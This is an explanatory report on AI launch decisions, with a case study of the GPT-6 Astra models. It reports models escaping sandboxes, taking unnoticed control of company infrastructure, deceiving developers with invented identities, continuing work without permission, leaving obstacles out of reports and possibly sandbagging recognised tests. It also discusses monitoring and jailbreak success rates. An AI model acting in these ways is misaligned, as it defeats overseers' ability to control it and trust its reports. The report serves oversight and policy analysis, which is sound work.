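The strictest threshold is also impractical to test. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 300,000 independent prompts without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.001%. For catastrophic harms, the developer therefore needs other evidence, such as tests of whether the model knows enough to help an attacker.

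An overall threshold has a similar fault even within the original four policy areas. If all ten of the repaired system's failures concerned self-harm, it would have failed on 5% of the 200 self-harm prompts but would still pass with an overall rate of 1.0%.

### Fixed thresholds, comparisons and reasoned cases

A fixed threshold is easy to explain, and hard to renegotiate if the developer sets it before seeing the result. But it applies only to one version of one test. If the developer replaces the test's prompts with harder ones, a safer model could fail the old threshold.

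A comparison with the previous model avoids this problem, because developers can run the new test on both models. It also helps answer the common practical question of whether the release would make things worse. However, the previous model may already have been unsafe, and small losses can add up. If a company accepts an increase in the violation rate of up to 0.5 percentage points at each release, six passing releases could raise the rate from 1% to 4%.

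The two models may also differ in how much damage a failure does. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the share of successful attacks fell by a factor of 4.8, from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If a successful attacker could do more than 4.8 times as much damage with Astra than with Sol, the expected damage from the same number of attacks would rise. The true threshold is probably lower, because OpenAI's choice of prompts probably exaggerates the improvement.

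The third approach is what safety engineers call a safety case. The developer writes down why it believes the system is safe enough for a particular use, gives evidence for each step and answers the main objections. For the invented product, the violation rate might be the main evidence on harassment. On fraud, the developer might also point out that new accounts can't send bulk email. On weapons, it might show that the model's knowledge is too limited to be dangerous.

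This approach suits severe harms better than a single number does, but it gives the developer more discretion, and someone who wants to launch can usually find an argument for ignoring a bad result. The developer can limit that discretion by writing down in advance which results would defeat the case. It could also keep fixed limits for each policy area and use the reasoned case for what they don't cover.

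### OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This level comes from its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks first published in 2023. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

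Crossing this capability threshold obliges OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards during development and before release, but doesn't forbid release. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold's definition. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to work on safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back one large training run for future versions until 28 August. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more cyber requests and added monitoring that can stop an agent when its reasoning or actions look unauthorised. It also tested whether the model would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. Without production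 safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In that announcement, it reported that refusals had risen from 59% to 91.5%, but gave no minimum rate that Astra had to reach. OpenAI therefore based the launch decision on a broader argument that included the refusal rate. This is defensible because the 8.5% of attacks that succeeded had to get past only the model's own refusals, while a real attacker would also face classifiers and monitoring. But outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the launch.

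OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September was gradual. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, some cybersecurity customers got access first, other paying customers were to follow, and users on the free and cheapest plans got no access. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that the widely available version can review code for security flaws but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack.

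An event during the development of GPT-6 Astra weakens the case for relying on monitoring. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and that staff did not notice immediately. OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring, but the event shows that an agent can do a lot before anyone intervenes.

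On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results on a pre-release version of Astra. The model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how the model invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, this happened in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

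These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The tests put the models in different situations, and OpenAI designed one of its own around the Hugging Face incident, so Astra may have improved mainly in situations OpenAI already knew about. Ability may also explain part of the difference, because a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts, even if it doesn't start more. Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. Robert Kirk of AISI still found the results concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had stated were real.

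OpenAI had at least some of AISI's results when it launched Astra, because the system card released that day included a section on AISI's alignment tests. But AISI's own report came out more than three weeks later, so customers who wanted to read it before adopting Astra had to wait.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission. It was also less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh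 that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions.

A low violation rate on harmful content would not have revealed these faults, because they concern how an agent works and what it reports afterwards. The press gave no figures for the model's score or the bar, so it's unclear how far the model fell short. The decision did not apply to the whole generation. On 26 October, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum covers tests of whether that model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

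OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The evidence was mixed, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which is about attempts to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

| Property | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Working attacks on recent browser flaws | 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% |
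| Attacks that extract the model's hidden reasoning | 0.2% succeeded, down from 54.0% |
| Jailbreak resistance | Worse in early tests, after which OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries |
| Reporting on its own work | Left out known obstacles more often |
| Recognising tests | More signs of it |
| Permitted cybersecurity work | Less useful |

A rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one would have blocked this release. OpenAI accepted some declines and tightened limits in response to others. The model now refuses more high-risk cyber requests by default, and at launch OpenAI planned to reduce those refusals only for a small group of separately approved users.

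The omitted obstacles are the hardest part of this decision to assess. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users, and then released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The problem may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Astra performed similarly on most alignment tests. But without rates for all three models on the same test, nobody outside the company can check whether it applied the same standard in both decisions.

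The large fall in extraction attacks is easier to interpret. OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. That hardly matters for a launch decision, since users get both, but it would matter to a customer who could turn a safeguard off.

Outside testers differed on what the model could do. The security firm Irregular found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model solved the firm's 15 hardest challenges or compromised a fully protected target. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model of 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168.

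Twelve successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be very high. AISI tested a version without the public guardrails, so the result shows how much damage a successful jailbreak might allow, but not how often a customer could carry out such an attack. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had also succeeded in every run it finished, though more slowly and at higher cost. The new release may therefore have added less risk than the headline suggests.

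### Outcomes between yes and no

A developer that isn't ready for a full launch can give access to fewer people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company started with a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reserve their most capable cybersecurity configurations for vetted users. Vetting reduces the number of attackers with access, but safety then depends on how well the company checks its customers and how well those customers protect their accounts.

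A developer can also release less of the product. The hypothetical developer could leave out role-play, where most of its harassment failures occurred, or launch without the ability to send emails. It could also add safeguards, but it would then need to test both the violation rate and the over-refusal rate again. A delay is useful only if the developer decides what it will do with the time and which result would end the delay.

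Finally, it can launch with monitoring and a trigger for withdrawal. Suppose the invented developer expects its monitors to find two severe harassment failures a day. It could decide in advance to switch off role-play on any day with seven or more. If failures occur independently at the expected rate, the trigger would go off by chance about once in 220 days. If the real rate were ten a day, the trigger would have an 87% chance of going off on the first day.

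Such a trigger works well for frequent harms that do limited damage. It would be useless for weapon instructions, because the first failure might already be a disaster. It also can't respond to failures that the monitors miss. Someone must have the authority to switch the feature off, even at night or during a sales campaign.

### Who makes the decision

The large developers have written frameworks for severe risks, and these mostly start from what a model could do, not from a violation rate.

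The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an internal safety group assess the safeguards and make a recommendation. Company leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, and a governance body must find the case adequate before general release. Meta's February 2025 framework sorted risks by severity. Meta could not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk, and it had to stop developing a model with critical risk.

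Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, relies on regular Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the risks of its models and explains its safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company also dropped a promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The rationale for such clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little if others carry on, but they also mean that a competitor's decision can lower the standard for a launch.

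OpenAI was under commercial pressure during the Astra releases. Hours after the first launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to paying users for a "messy rollout", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These circumstances show how much a delay could cost, but they don't prove that OpenAI lowered its standards.

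Jackson thinks that OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should make such decisions alone. He argues that companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models, and that less careful competitors may not show the same restraint. Companies also have a financial reason to be cautious, since, as Jackson points out, some investors have reacted badly to safety concerns. Although the developer knows the model best and has just shown that it can hold one back, one good decision doesn't make the next one reliable, and outsiders can't easily count the cases in which a company should have held a model back and didn't.

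Outside evaluators can help if they get the model early enough, with and without its safeguards, and are free to publish what they find. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public, so the results came too late for those launches. Outside tests can also correct a developer's estimate of the harm a failure might do. According to the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. The blogger suspects the model held back because it recognised OpenAI's tests, but the two sets of tests may instead measure different skills.

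Government review is another check, but its value depends on what the reviewers examine. Altman told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures. That could mean they found the measures adequate, or that they lacked the time or information to object.

### Legal duties on test results

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A company that signs the EU's code of practice agrees to send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market, and to keep the supporting records for at least ten years. The code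 generally calls for independent outside evaluation, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when no qualified evaluator is available.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. By the time they release a new frontier model, large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

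These laws don't set a maximum violation rate. A developer can comply with the documentation rules and still choose a threshold that is too loose, although its published reasons may make that choice harder to defend. The laws also focus on very large harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harassment by a chatbot would not normally qualify, however often it happened.

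The invented developer is probably too small for either law to apply to its model. It would still be sensible to keep the prompts, responses, model version, settings and human labels, along with a dated record of the launch threshold. Otherwise nobody could later check whether the developer chose 2% before or after seeing the test result.
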